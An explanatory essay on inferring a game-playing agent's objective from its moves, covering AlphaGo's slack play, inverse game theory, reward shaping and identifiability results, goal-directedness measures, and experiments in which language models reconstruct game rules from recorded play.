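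AlphaGo's play fits the first objective. *SAI, a Sensible Artificial Intelligence that plays Go* (2018) notes that programs of this type choose suboptimal moves when they are ahead and often win by small margins. Pasqualini and colleagues attribute this to the training reward, which was 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, whatever the margin. When several moves are certain to win, this reward doesn't favor the one that keeps the most points.

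A slack move of this kind is good evidence, though a single one could be a mistake. Suppose a player has four winning moves, three of which give up points. A player who considers only the chance of winning will choose among them at random and give up points 75% of the time. One who wants the largest margin, and finds the best move 90% of the time, will give up points 10% of the time. Each slack move therefore favours the win-only objective by 7.5 to 1, while each best move favours the largest-margin objective by 3.6 to 1.

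The observer should also check when the slack moves occur. A player who wants points but is bad at endgames will lose points in close games as well as easy ones. A player who wants only to win should be careless only when the game isn't close. *SAI* (2019), a follow-up to the earlier paper, adds that AlphaGo-like programs also play badly when they are far behind, again because hardly any move changes their chance of winning. Ordinary weakness would not easily explain bad play confined to lopsided games.

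A narrow final score is weaker evidence. AlphaGo beat Ke Jie, then the world's top player, by half a point, the smallest possible margin. Tom's Hardware's *'AlphaGo' AI Scores Narrow Win Against Ke Jie, World's Top 'Go' Player* cautions that a final score doesn't always show how close a game was, and cites DeepMind founder Demis Hassabis as saying that AlphaGo doesn't try to win by large margins. But two evenly matched players who were both trying to score as many points as possible could also finish half a point apart.

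Individual moves can also be misleading. In the fifth game against Lee, AlphaGo let a group of its stones die at move 58. Fan writes that this looked foolish to a human seeking the best move, yet the program's estimate of its chance of winning barely changed. The dead stones later made a different attack possible, so the sacrifice may have done less harm than it appeared to, and an observer might be wrong to count it as a slack move.

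Pasqualini and colleagues tested the opposite reward by training a program, Leela Zero Score, to predict the difference in points on a small Go board. It lost 14 of 15 games against a strong amateur, although it had been clearly ahead in several. In balanced positions, it often tried to increase its lead instead of accepting a narrow win, and lost as a result. A player that values the margin would be expected to do this, but bad judgment could also explain some of the losses. The training also indirectly rewarded winning, because a new version replaced the old one only if it won at least 55% of their matches, by any margin.

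Some programs combine the two objectives. *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (2019) describes KataGo, whose payoff has the form

*Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* gives as sign(*x*) + *c*·*f*((*x* − *x*₀)/*b*),

where *f* rises with the margin and *c* sets how much the margin counts. The developers first set *c* to 0.5 and later to 0.4. Before each move, the program also resets *x*₀ to the margin it currently expects. The value of a ten-point win therefore depends on how well the game is going, and an observer who looked for one fixed payoff for each final score would not find it.

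### What opponents add

In the Nim example, each move was valued on the assumption that the opponent would reply perfectly. In general, a move's value depends on what the opponent will do, which also depends on the payoffs. Inverse game theory is the study of which payoffs could explain the behaviour of several players at once. Researchers usually assume that the players are in a Nash equilibrium, which means that no player could do better by changing only their own strategy. *Evaluating Strategic Structures in Multi-Agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Fu, Tacchetti and colleagues, 2021) points out that infinitely many games can share a single equilibrium.

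Equilibrium play can reveal very little about a game's rules. In rock paper scissors, two perfect players each choose rock, paper and scissors a third of the time. They would do the same if the rules were reversed so that rock beat paper, paper beat scissors and scissors beat rock. An observer who saw only their choices could never learn which rules applied.

Unequal stakes would change how often players make each choice, but would not solve this problem. Suppose that winning with stone is worth 2 points and any other win is worth 1. Perfect players choose paper half the time, and stone and scissors a quarter of the time each. Against such an opponent, all three choices have an expected payoff of 0. Reversing every payoff leaves these expected payoffs at 0, so the same strategies are also an equilibrium of the reversed game.

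Players' mistakes can help an observer distinguish the game from its reversed version. Against an opponent who chooses almost at random, stone earns about a third of a point per round on average and scissors loses about a third. Very noisy players will therefore choose stone slightly more often than scissors, and in the reversed game they will do the opposite. The observer still has to assume that players make better choices more often than worse ones.

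Barbara, Poiani and colleagues (2026) studied how many rounds an observer needs to find all the payoffs that fit an equilibrium in *Optimal Rates for Feasible Payoff Set Estimation in Games*. These payoffs always include the case where every payoff is zero, because then no player can gain by changing strategy. Their results cover both zero-sum games, in which one player's gain is the other's loss, and general games.

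For exact equilibria, they found that no number of rounds is enough to infer the payoffs in the worst case. Suppose a player always seems to choose B over A. If she never chooses A, then B is at least as good for her. But if she plays perfectly and chooses A once in a billion rounds, A and B must be exactly equal for her. These two cases imply very different sets of payoffs, and no realistic record would be long enough to tell them apart.

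The problem becomes solvable if the observer knows that players choose each move either never or with at least some minimum probability. If that minimum is 1%, she needs about 300 rounds to have a 95% chance of seeing a particular move that players choose 1% of the time. She then needs more rounds to estimate how often players choose each move. Allowing slightly imperfect play also makes the problem solvable, but the smaller the allowed imperfection, the more rounds she needs.

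Liao, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Decoding Rewards in Competitive Games*, assumed noisily rational players in zero-sum games instead. In that model, the relative frequency of two moves reveals the difference between their expected payoffs:

*v*(*a*) − *v*(*b*) = (1/β) · ln(P(*a*) / P(*b*)).

For example, if β is 1 and a player chooses paper twice as often as rock, paper must be worth ln 2 (about 0.69) points more than rock against that opponent. A player with *m* moves provides *m* − 1 independent comparisons, and an opponent with *n* moves provides *n* − 1. Rock paper scissors therefore gives four equations, which are too few to determine the nine entries in its payoff table.

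The observer needs other knowledge to fill the gap. Liao and colleagues assume that she can describe the payoffs using a smaller set of unknown numbers. They prove that she can find these numbers uniquely if and only if she has as many independent equations as unknowns. Suppose she knows what beats what, and wants to learn only how much each of the three kinds of win is worth. She has four equations for the three unknowns, but only two are independent. Both players face the same choices and play the same way, so the second player's two equations repeat the first player's. If she learns the value of one kind of win from another source, she can work out the other two.

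She also needs to know β, because without it she can't tell a careful player in a low-stakes game from a careless player in a high-stakes one. In *Blind Inverse Game Theory*, which builds on an earlier version of Liao and colleagues' work, Virk, Amaglobeli and Syed (2025) resolve this by fixing the overall size of the payoffs in advance. In a simulated game with 20 moves per player, they fixed it at values from a tenth to ten times the true size and still recovered the relative payoffs accurately. Relative payoffs are usually enough to infer a win condition, since it makes little difference whether a win counts as 1 or 100.

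Both groups extend their results to games with many successive positions, but the observer then has to separate the immediate payoff of a move from the value of the position it leads to. General theorems about rewards cover the ambiguity that remains. An observer of a board game often starts with more knowledge than these results assume. If she knows that payoffs come only at the end, and that the game is either Nim or misère Nim, she can tell which it is from a few moves made in the right positions.

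An opponent can also prevent a player from revealing an objective. *Auto-Encoding Bayesian Inverse Games* (2024) describes a program that infers how fast another driver wants to go. The program can soon infer this from the driver's speed if the road ahead is clear, but a driver who wants to go fast has to go slowly behind a slower car, so the program's estimate stays close to its prior. As with the 84 uninformative positions in Nim, the observer can either wait for the situation to change or choose positions to test.

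When the evidence leaves several games possible, the observer can plan for all of them at once. In *Bayesian Multiagent Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Policy Recommendation*, Martin and Sandholm had a program watch two players in a zero-sum game without seeing their rewards, then recommend a strategy for one of them. The program used Bayes' theorem to draw a sample of games that could explain the play, then looked for a strategy that did well across the sample. In every environment they tested, this worked better than planning for the single most probable game or copying the player.

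For example, an observer might think there is a 60% chance that two actions have payoffs of 1 and 0, and a 40% chance that their payoffs are 0 and 2. The first action is better in the more probable game, but its expected payoff is only 0.6, compared with 0.8 for the second.

Fu and colleagues simplify the problem by treating the other players' strategies as fixed and inferring each player's reward separately. The rewards they recover explain the observed play but can produce bad behaviour when the opponents change. For example, if an opponent always chooses stone, a reward for choosing paper explains the other player's behaviour perfectly. A program that maximized this reward would keep choosing paper against an opponent who always chose scissors, and would lose every round.

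## How far a policy fixes the reward behind it

An observer can explain any moves by supposing that the player doesn't care what happens. If every outcome is worth zero, no move is better than any other, so every policy is optimal. In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, Ng and Russell (2000) described all the rewards for which a given policy is optimal, which always include zero. They proposed choosing the reward under which the observed policy beats the alternatives by the largest margin. This gives a usable answer, but the player's behaviour provides no evidence that its true reward has a large margin.

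In this research, a reward is a number attached to any move, and the payoff of a game is a reward on the last move. A player's mistakes can rule out a reward that is zero on every move. With that reward, a noisily rational player would choose every move equally often, so any steady preference between moves shows that the reward is not zero everywhere. Many other rewards would still fit the player's choices.

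### Different rewards, same moves

Suppose a game has three states, A, B and C. Play starts at A and ends at C, and the player can go directly or through B. The table gives two sets of rewards for this game.

| | Original reward | Shaped reward |
|---|---|---|
| Move from A to B | 1 | −11 |
| Move from B to C | 4 | 14 |
| Move from A to C | 2 | 0 |
| Total through B | 5 | 3 |
| Total going straight to C | 2 | 0 |

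The player will behave the same way under both rewards, because the route through B is better by 3 points in each column. The rewards look very different, though, and someone who saw only the second column might think that the player hates going to B.

The second column comes from the first by potential shaping, which follows the formula

*R*′(*s*, *a*, *s*′) = *R*(*s*, *a*, *s*′) + γ·Φ(*s*′) − Φ(*s*).

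Here move *a* takes the player from state *s* to state *s*′. The potential Φ can be any number for each state, except final states, where it must be 0. The discount factor γ is the value of a reward one move later relative to the same reward now. In the example, γ is 1, and the potentials are 2 for A, −10 for B and 0 for C. The move from A to B therefore earns 1 − 10 − 2 = −11. The player loses 10 on entering B and gets it back on leaving, so the total reward for every route falls by 2, the potential of the starting state A.

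Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) proved in *Policy invariance under reward transformations* that potential-based shaping never changes which policies are optimal. Multiplying all the rewards by a positive number doesn't either. Without more knowledge of the environment, no other change to the rewards can be guaranteed to keep the same policies optimal.

One such change is redistribution over next states, which is any change to the rewards that keeps the expected reward of every move the same. It matters when a move has several possible results. For example, a bet on a fair coin might pay 2 for heads and 0 for tails, or 1 either way. The expected reward is 1 in both cases, so a player who cares only about expected reward will treat the two bets alike. Redistribution can also give any reward to a result that never happens.

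### What each kind of player reveals

Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, worked out exactly which rewards remain possible when an observer knows a player's whole policy, for three kinds of player. An optimal player makes only the best moves, and they assume it sometimes makes each one when several tie. Their noisily rational player values each move as if it would play perfectly afterwards. A maximum-entropy player maximizes its total reward plus a bonus for keeping its choices random.

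The last two can prefer different options. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) gives the example of a traveller choosing between a direct train and a route with several changes, which is slightly faster if she makes every connection. The direct train is better for someone who expects to make mistakes, and a maximum-entropy player may behave as if it expects to make them.

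| Player | What its policy determines | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal | Which moves are best in each state | Any change to the reward that keeps the same best moves |
| Noisily rational, with known β | How much worse each move is than the best one | Shaping and redistribution |
| Maximum-entropy, with a known bonus | The reward, to the same extent | Shaping and redistribution |

The noisily rational player reveals more than the optimal one because the frequency of each mistake shows how much reward it loses. If an optimal player never chooses a move, an observer learns only that the move is not among the best, and it might be slightly worse or far worse.

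These results require the observer to know what kind of player she is watching. Skalse and Abate also studied what happens when she is wrong about this. If she assumes a noisily rational player, she will still identify the best moves as long as the real player tries every move at least occasionally and chooses the best ones most often. She will still rank all policies correctly only if her mistake is limited to the value of β. If she assumes an optimal player, Skalse and Abate found no kind of mistake that is safe in general.

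### When the ambiguity matters

Shaping and redistribution are harmless if the observer uses the reward in the environment where she learned it. Both leave the ranking of all policies unchanged, so a program that maximizes the inferred reward also maximizes the true one. An optimal player's policy is enough to identify the best policies, but usually not enough to rank the others.

The original and shaped rewards can favor different routes when the environment changes. In the three-state game, suppose a new player halves the value of a reward for each move of delay, so γ is 0.5. Under the original reward, the route through B is worth 1 + 0.5 × 4 = 3, which is still more than 2. Under the shaped reward, it is worth −11 + 0.5 × 14 = −4, which is less than 0. An observer who had inferred the shaped reward would therefore direct the new player away from B, even though the route through B is better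 under the original reward.

A small change in γ can be enough. If the potential of B is −1,000 instead of −10, the shaped rewards are −1,001 for entering B and 1,004 for leaving it. Lowering γ from 1 to 0.99 then makes the route through B look worse than going straight to C.

A change in the rules can have the same effect. Suppose the player can take 1.5 points instead of betting on the coin. With a fair coin, it should refuse both bets. If the coin comes up heads 90% of the time, the bet that pays 2 for heads is worth 1.8, so the player should take it, but it should still refuse the bet that always pays 1.

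Skalse and Abate measure the distance between rewards on a scale from 0, for rewards that rank all policies the same way, to 1, for rewards that rank them in the opposite order. They prove that any error in the assumed γ or next-state probabilities, however small, can leave an inferred reward at a distance of 1 from the true one. The only exception for γ is an environment in which the player's moves don't affect what happens next. This worst-case result depends on allowing rewards as strange as those in the last example, which an observer has good reason to exclude in most games.

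### What the rules of a game add

Suppose the observer knows the rules of a game that involves no chance and always ends. Rewards come only at the end, and the player doesn't discount them. For now, the player acts alone, as in a puzzle. It is noisily rational, and the observer knows its β and how often it chooses each move in every state.

Take any two sets of payoffs that fit this policy. They can differ only by shaping, because without chance, redistribution affects only impossible moves. On a move that doesn't end the game, both rewards are 0, so the shaping formula becomes

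0 = 0 + Φ(*s*′) − Φ(*s*).

The potential is therefore the same before and after the move. This is true of every such move, so all the states before the end have the same potential, *k*, as the starting state. On the last move the potential goes from *k* to 0, so the new payoff at every ending is the old payoff minus *k*.

For example, a player at a fork goes left 88% of the time and right 12%, and β is 2. The left exit must be worth (1/2) · ln(0.88/0.12), or about 1 point, more than the right. Payoffs of 1 and 0 fit, and so do 5 and 4. If the observer knows that a win is worth 1 and a loss 0, only payoffs of 1 and 0 remain possible, and the player wins by going left.

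Allowing draws can make the payoffs uncertain again. At the same fork, the left exit could be a win and the right a draw, with payoffs of 1 and 0, or the left could be a draw and the right a loss, with payoffs of 0 and −1. This ambiguity disappears in any game where wins, draws and losses are all possible, such as tic-tac-toe, because adding the same nonzero amount to all three payoffs would put at least one outside the permitted values. A game with only one possible result stays ambiguous, but the player's choices in it don't affect the payoff.

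Skalse and Abate leave environments with several players to future work, but the argument extends to two-player zero-sum games. Suppose both players are noisily rational and value each position by the result of perfect play from there. How often a player chooses each move then reveals the differences in value between the positions it can move to. Each position is worth as much as the best position that the player whose turn it is can move to. If a second set of payoffs produces the same move frequencies and adds *k* to the value of one position, it must also add *k* to the other positions the player could have chosen and to the position it moved from, and so on through the whole game.

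This strong result explains why a few well-placed moves were enough to identify the winner's rule in Nim, but it depends on each of its assumptions.

If rewards can also come during play, the ambiguity from reward shaping returns in full. In a box-pushing puzzle, for example, one player might earn a point at the end for every box in a hole, while another earns a point whenever a box goes in and loses one whenever a box comes out. Their totals are always equal, so they play the same way. An observer can't tell whether a player values the pushes or the final arrangement, but the difference matters only if something interrupts the game.

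Discounting is less of a problem if the observer knows the discount factor γ. The potential must then grow by a factor of 1/γ with every move, so the shift in payoffs depends on how long the game lasts. In tic-tac-toe, X can win on its third, fourth or fifth turn, and any such shift would give these wins different payoffs. If the observer doesn't know γ, she may misread the payoffs. To a player with a γ of 0.9, a win two moves later is worth only 0.81 times as much. An observer who assumed no discounting would conclude that the later win had a lower payoff, perhaps because the player disliked crowded boards.

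When a game involves chance, reward can again be redistributed among outcomes without changing the policy, even if the only payoffs are for winning and losing. If a game ends with the toss of a fair coin, a player who wins on heads and one who wins on tails have the same chance of winning and will make the same moves before the toss. An opponent who moves at random creates the same difficulty.

A flawless player's moves don't reveal how it ranks outcomes it never has to choose between. When it can win, draw or lose, it always takes the win, so an observer can't tell how it ranks a draw against a loss. To find out, she needs to see it play from a position where it can only draw or lose.

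She may also not see every state. A noisily rational player will eventually visit every state it can reach, but in a game as large as chess, no record will ever be long enough to include them all. An optimal player may never visit some of them. Skalse and colleagues show that the rewards in those unvisited states can be almost anything, as long as they don't make it worthwhile for the player to leave its usual path. For example, a room the player never enters might contain a small prize or a trap.

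The value of β matters least. If the observer knows that β is positive and that a win is worth 1 more than a loss, she can work out β from the frequencies.

Even if every assumption holds, the observer has to estimate the policy from a limited number of moves. Skalse and Abate prove that an arbitrarily small error in the policy can reverse the inferred reward. Their proof uses players who are almost indifferent. If a player goes left 50.1% of the time, the observer could easily infer the wrong preference, but she is unlikely to make that mistake if the player goes left 88% of the time.

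### When the player's rationality is unknown

At the fork, the observer knew how the player turned payoffs into moves. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) ask what she can infer without knowing this. They focus mainly on human preferences, but much of their argument applies to any player.

We can divide a player into a reward and a planner. The planner is whatever turns the reward into a policy, and it includes all of the player's skill and biases. The observer sees only the policy and has to work out both parts.

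Their next step is that every reward is compatible with every policy, because the planner might ignore the reward. Here are five ways to explain a tic-tac-toe player who is good but not perfect:

| What the planner does | Reward |
|---|---|
| Tries to maximize the reward, with some blind spots | 1 for a win, −1 for a loss |
| Tries to minimize the reward, with the same blind spots | −1 for a win, 1 for a loss |
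| Ignores the reward and follows a fixed list of moves | 0 for everything |
| Makes the move with the highest immediate reward | 1 for each move on the list, 0 for others |
| Makes the move with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for each move on the list, 0 for others |

All five produce the same move in every position, so observing the player further cannot tell them apart. Most people would intend the first.

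Scientists often deal with this kind of problem by preferring the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest program that describes both the planner and the reward. Given a program for the first explanation, running its planner on its reward produces the player's moves. A few more lines of code turn these moves into any of the last three explanations, so none of those three can be much more complex than the first. The second needs only two extra minus signs. A preference for simplicity therefore won't reliably choose the intended explanation over its opposite.

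Armstrong and Mindermann then argue, but do not prove, that the intended explanation of a person is much more complex than the last three, so a preference for simplicity would favour the wrong ones. In one experiment they cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods. A full account of those people would have to include how strong this effect is and why it seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. People also disagree about which choices are rational, and the same person may change her mind.

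The conjecture is less convincing for games. The shortest program that plays perfect tic-tac-toe probably searches ahead and tests for a line, so the intended explanation is about as short as any. The program that "ignores the reward" would still have to produce its list of moves, and the shortest way would be to run the same search, with the win condition built into the planner. An observer who found this program would have learned a great deal about the game, but she could not use simplicity to tell whether the player wanted a line or wanted to avoid one.

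This has serious consequences for a program that tries to help the player. Armstrong and Mindermann apply an earlier theorem about unreliable rewards to show that, whatever the program does, some reward that fits the player's behaviour makes it fall short of the best possible result by at least half the worst possible shortfall.

They consider several possible solutions. One is to choose a different programming language. They agree that someone could design a language in which the intended explanation was the shortest, but only by already knowing that explanation. Another is to count running time as well as length. The fourth explanation seems slow, because it has to check every possible move against the list. But a planner that can read the reward's code could recognize the list and use it directly.

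Requiring the planner and the reward to be about equally complex would exclude the last three explanations. But an explanation that used the third in some positions and the fourth in others could still meet the requirement, if the positions were divided so that the planner and the reward were about equally complex. The requirement also wouldn't exclude the second explanation, because its planner and reward are as complex as those in the first.

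The most natural objection is that people infer each other's goals all the time and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann reply that people must share assumptions about what others want and what counts as roughly rational, and that these assumptions don't come from observing behaviour. They see this as a reason for optimism, because a few simple assumptions might be enough for a program too. For example, assuming that β is positive rules out the second explanation. Learning the planner from data is harder. Skalse and Abate report that Shah and colleagues (2019) tried to learn the planner and the reward in two separate steps and ran into significant practical difficulties.

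Examining how the player computes its moves may also help identify its reward. In Armstrong and Mindermann's example, Alice is playing poker against Bob and has a hand that loses only if he holds two particular cards. Bob has been betting confidently, and Alice calls. She may want his money and expect to win because of the cards, or she may want to flatter him by losing and expect to lose because he seems confident. A program that calculated her chances of winning from the cards and called when they were above 50% would support the first reading, while one that calculated them from Bob's behaviour and called when they were below 50% would support the second. This works only if the observer knows what the program's variables stand for.

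*Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, a follow-up post, adds that if two theories always make the same predictions, evidence can never change their relative probability. Either theory is enough to predict Alice's next move, but someone who wants to help her has to choose between them.

### One player in several environments

The earlier examples of shaping and redistribution also suggest that an observer could detect them by changing the conditions of play. In the three-state game, the original and shaped rewards lead to the same route when γ is 1 but to different routes when it is 0.5. An observer who saw the same player at both values would know which reward was wrong. Likewise, if a player could choose whether to settle the game by tossing a biased coin, an observer would learn from that choice whether the player wins on heads or tails.

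Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) turned this idea into a theorem about maximum-entropy players. If the reward stays the same, the player's policies under two different discount factors, or in environments that differ enough, determine the reward up to a constant. Armstrong and Mindermann describe a similar result by Amin and Singh (2016) for optimal players. If the observer can watch the player in environments with every possible kind of transition, she can find the reward up to a constant and a positive scale, neither of which affects what the player prefers.

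Watching a player in more environments doesn't help when the observer doesn't know how it plans, because a player that minimizes the negative of a reward behaves the same in every environment as one that maximizes the reward. The theorems also assume that the player keeps the same reward across environments. That is reasonable for a person who moves to a bigger board, but whether a trained program does so may be what the observer is trying to find out.

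### Whether any objective predicts the moves

Most of these methods return a reward for any policy, even if the player isn't pursuing anything. In *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) instead measure how much a proposed objective helps predict what the player does. They take this idea from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who held that we may attribute goals to a system when doing so is useful for predicting it. Others think having a goal requires more than this.

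Their measure, maximum entropy goal-directedness, takes a candidate objective and works out how a maximum-entropy player would pursue it at every level of skill. It then finds the level that best predicts the real player and compares the result with random guessing. For a single decision with *n* options, the score is

max over β of E[ln P_β(*a*)] − ln(1/*n*),

where P_β(*a*) is the predicted probability of the move the player makes, and E is the average over the player's moves.

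MacDermott and colleagues give the example of a mouse that can go left or right, with cheese on one side. Suppose it goes towards the cheese 80% of the time. The best prediction gives that move a probability of 80%, and the average logarithm of the probability assigned to the mouse's actual move is 0.8 · ln 0.8 + 0.2 · ln 0.2, or about −0.50. Random guessing averages ln 0.5, or about −0.69. The score is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always finds the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for a choice between two options, and one that moves at random scores 0.

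A mouse that always avoids the cheese also scores 0.69, because the measure allows β to be negative. A high score therefore shows that the cheese matters to the mouse's behaviour, but not whether the mouse seeks or avoids it. MacDermott and colleagues point out that one could give a negative score to players who do worse than chance. This would distinguish the two mice by assuming that players are trying to succeed.

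An observer with no particular objective in mind can search a family of objectives and keep the highest score. MacDermott and colleagues tried this in CliffWorld, a 4-by-10 grid in which an agent tries to reach a goal in the corner without being blown off a cliff. As they made the agent's moves more random, its score fell towards zero, both for the true reward and for the best reward they could find.

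In a second experiment, they made the task easier by enlarging the goal from one square to up to four along each of two edges. The agents still played optimally, but their scores for the true reward fell because more policies would now succeed. The scores for the best reward in the family stayed high. The agents always went to the nearest goal squares, so a reward for only those squares predicted their moves better than the true reward did.

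The narrower goal predicted better, even though the researchers had computed the policy from the broader one, so prediction can favor the wrong objective. The same choice arises for the tic-tac-toe program that completes only central lines. A higher predictive score for the narrow goal would not settle which goal the program has.

The score also depends on what the candidate objectives can reward. If they can reward the moves themselves, every policy without randomness gets the maximum score, because one can always invent a reward for making exactly those moves, as in the fourth explanation of the tic-tac-toe player. MacDermott and colleagues avoid this problem by considering only rewards for states. But the score may be misleadingly low if the observer leaves out what the player cares about.

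Finally, the score covers only the situations the player reaches. Two policies that differ in a single move at the start may lead to different parts of the environment and receive very different scores, even if they would act identically everywhere else. An objective can also predict a player well in familiar situations and fail in new ones.

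## Testing rival reconstructions in chosen positions

An observer who can choose the positions an agent plays from can test rival objectives instead of waiting for a wrong one to fail. She lists the rules or goals that fit everything she has seen, finds a position where they predict different moves, and sets it up. She then drops the candidates that predicted the wrong move and looks for a position where the remaining ones disagree.

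This may take very few tests. Suppose she has watched the invented tic-tac-toe program win a few training games, always along the middle row or column. At least four goals fit these wins, but testing the program in two positions is enough to tell them apart.

| Lines the program wants | With two X's in the top row | With two X's on the diagonal from top right to bottom left |
|---|---|---|
| Any line | Completes it | Completes it |
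| Any line except that diagonal | Completes it | Plays elsewhere |
| Any line through the centre | Plays elsewhere | Completes it |
| Any line through the centre except that diagonal | Plays elsewhere | Plays elsewhere |

The program plays elsewhere both times, which leaves only the last goal. For a fair test, O must have no threat that X needs to block, and X must have another worthwhile move. Otherwise the program might complete the line for another reason. If it always makes the same move in the same position, repeating a position gives no new information, but one with two X's in the left column would be a new test. As before, though, we can't tell from its moves whether its goal includes only three lines, or includes all eight and it fails to detect the other five.

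Sometimes the observer can't set up a position and has to reach it through play. In Nim with heaps of 3, 4 and 5, the positions that show whether a player wants to take the last counter have exactly one heap of 2 or more. An observer who joins the game as the opponent can steer towards one of these, but this gives the player a winning position whether taking the last counter wins or loses. Researchers can also change the environment, as they did when they moved the coin in the video game CoinRun.

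An investigator who chooses the tests also seems to interpret them better. In *Are Large Language Models Reliable AI Scientists?*, Geng, Arumugam and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4o, a language model from 2024, to identify hidden systems, such as a program that turns a list of numbers into a single number. When the examples were random, GPT-4o stopped improving after about ten, while a Bayesian method kept improving. GPT-4o did better when it could choose further inputs itself. When the researchers then gave it the same inputs and outputs as plain data, without the reasoning behind them, it did worse than when it had chosen them, so part of the benefit came from testing its own guesses.

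### A rule that random games rarely reach

This procedure only separates candidates the observer has thought of. To find other mistakes, she can check a reconstructed game against recorded play. When language models write world models as code, researchers usually do this check with random games. *When a Verified World Model Still Loses* (Aguilar Martín, 2026) showed that a program can pass this check perfectly and still lose because a rule is missing.

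For small games with complete rules, the check worked well. One tic-tac-toe program that passed also matched the true game in all 5,478 reachable positions. Aguilar Martín then added a rule to the generalized chess game that Murphy and his colleagues had invented. In that game, a player wins by capturing the enemy general. Under the added rule, if both generals are still on the board after the players have made 100 moves in total, the player with more pieces wins. Without this rule, such a game is a draw.

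Random players usually lose a general long before the limit, so the new rule decided only 76 of 3,000 random games (2.5%). Players that planned ahead kept their generals safe for longer, and 43% of their games reached the limit in one measurement and 28% in another.

A program without the new rule still has a transition accuracy of 100% unless one of the recorded games ends by that rule. Aguilar Martín matched a planner that used such a program against one that used the true rules. The planner with the incomplete program won 0.404 of its games, counting a draw as half a win, compared with 0.495 when both planners had the true rules. Each figure comes from 2,400 games, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. The program was right about more than 98% of the positions its planner visited, but its few errors determined the outcome of some games.

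Aguilar Martín used a hand-written program for this measurement so that the missing rule would be its only fault. In a second experiment, GPT-5.4-mini wrote 20 programs from rules that left out the addition. The nine that passed the check won only 34.5% of their games, perhaps because they had other faults too. None of the nine had been checked against a game that the missing rule decided, and all ten programs that had been checked against one failed.

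### How many random games are enough

Aguilar Martín gives a formula for the expected harm from a missing rule:

harm = play cost × (1 − rarity)^*N*.

The play cost is how much a planner's win rate falls when its program lacks the rule. Rarity is the probability that a random game reveals the rule, and *N* is the number of random games in the check. The probability that none of them reveals the rule is (1 − rarity)^*N*.

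In the chess example, the play cost is 0.495 − 0.404 = 0.091 and the rarity is 2.5%.

| Random games in the check | Chance that none reveals the rule | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 88% | 0.080 |
| 20 | 60% | 0.055 |
| 100 | 8% | 0.007 |

The expected harm is an average over two outcomes. With 20 games, there is a 60% chance that the check misses the rule and the planner loses the full 0.091, and a 40% chance that the planner loses nothing. Murphy's system used only five games, but it also received the full rules in words.

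An observer would need 182 random games to have a 99% chance of seeing the rule at least once. If she already suspected the rule, she would need only one test, in which the game reaches the limit while one player has more pieces.

The formula treats the play cost as the same however rare the rule is. This seems reasonable for the chess example. When Aguilar Martín raised the move limit from 30 to 100, the share of random games that reached it fell from 44% to 7%, while the share of planners' games that reached it stayed between 18% and 28%. But rules that are both rare and important may be unusual. Aguilar Martín tried five extra rules in Connect Four and found none that were both, because anything a planner could force also happened often in random play. For example, a rule that a two-by-two square wins had a large effect on planners, but it also decided 38% of random games.

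### When examples did not teach the rule

The formula also assumes that a learner will adopt any rule its records reveal. In Aguilar Martín's experiments, the language models GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4-mini did not, although each received 54 recorded moves that demonstrated the missing rule and had 12 rounds to correct its program. Both reached 95.9% accuracy but never added the rule. GPT-5.4-mini got the rule right on its first attempt when the written rules included it.

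In a larger experiment, the two models wrote 120 programs, starting from 40, 120 or 200 games each, and none contained the rule. Aguilar Martín later found that the error messages had not shown the models the correct payoffs. He fixed this and repeated the experiment with 12 programs. All 12 still lacked the rule, although nine got nearly everything else right.

The models had also received written rules that made a game reaching the limit a draw, which the records contradicted. In a small test, Claude Sonnet noticed the mismatch but kept the draw because it "already matched the specification". An observer who starts without a rulebook wouldn't face this conflict, but removing the written rules didn't solve the problem. In five attempts to write the original generalized chess game from records alone, no program passed the check.

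Newer models have discovered win conditions that weren't described to them in the ARC-AGI-3 games, where they could choose actions and test their predictions. Aguilar Martín's result is therefore better evidence about what language models can infer from a fixed description and many examples than about what they can infer in general.

### One skilled game among 2,000

Aguilar Martín built another game, Beacon, in which a single well-chosen playthrough exposes an error that thousands of random ones miss. Each player has a hidden type, 0 or 1. On each of a player's eight turns, one of two actions is safe and the other loses immediately. Which one is safe depends on the player's type and the turn number. If both players survive, each guesses the other's type, and a player wins by being the only one to guess correctly. The guess is easy for a player who knows the rules, because every safe action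 reveals the type of the player who took it.

Aguilar Martín gave one planner a version of the game with a deliberate error that made it infer the wrong type in the final round. Two random players both survive to that round only once in 65,536 games, so a check with 2,000 random games has a 97% chance of missing the error. The faulty version passed all 8,156 comparisons in such a check. Its planner then lost all 1,200 games against a planner with the correct version, whereas two planners with the correct version always draw.

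Next, Aguilar Martín replaced one of the 2,000 random games with a game between planners that used the true rules. Four of 8,190 comparisons then failed, and the check rejected the faulty version. A search that followed the true game to its deepest positions also found the error, after examining only 17 positions. The search took little compute because every unsafe action in Beacon ends the game. In most games, the number of positions grows too quickly for such a search.

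Beacon is artificial, and its error concerns what a player can infer about hidden information, but skilled play can expose a missing win condition in the same way. An observer of a skilled agent already has games that reach the positions where such rules matter. But she may not have the right answer to compare her reconstruction with. Aguilar Martín could consult the true game, but an observer without payoff labels sees only that play stopped.

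### Probing a program by playing against it

In *RevengeBench*, Rahmani, Dziadzio and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models can reconstruct a hidden game-playing program by watching it play and designing opponents for it. The benchmark contains 75 such programs, 15 for each of five games, including poker and BattleSnake, in which snakes move around a grid and compete for food. Language models originally wrote the programs for coding tournaments.

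The learner is also a language model. In each of five rounds, it sees the hidden program play against 20 opponents, and it can write up to five opponents of its own. It then writes a program meant to make the same moves. The learner cannot place the hidden program in a chosen position, so it has to write an opponent that leads the game there.

In one BattleSnake run, GPT-5 guessed that the hidden program avoided unsafe squares and headed for the nearest food. This didn't explain whether the program would move horizontally or vertically when both brought it closer, so GPT-5 looked for positions with that choice. It concluded that the program preferred vertical moves.

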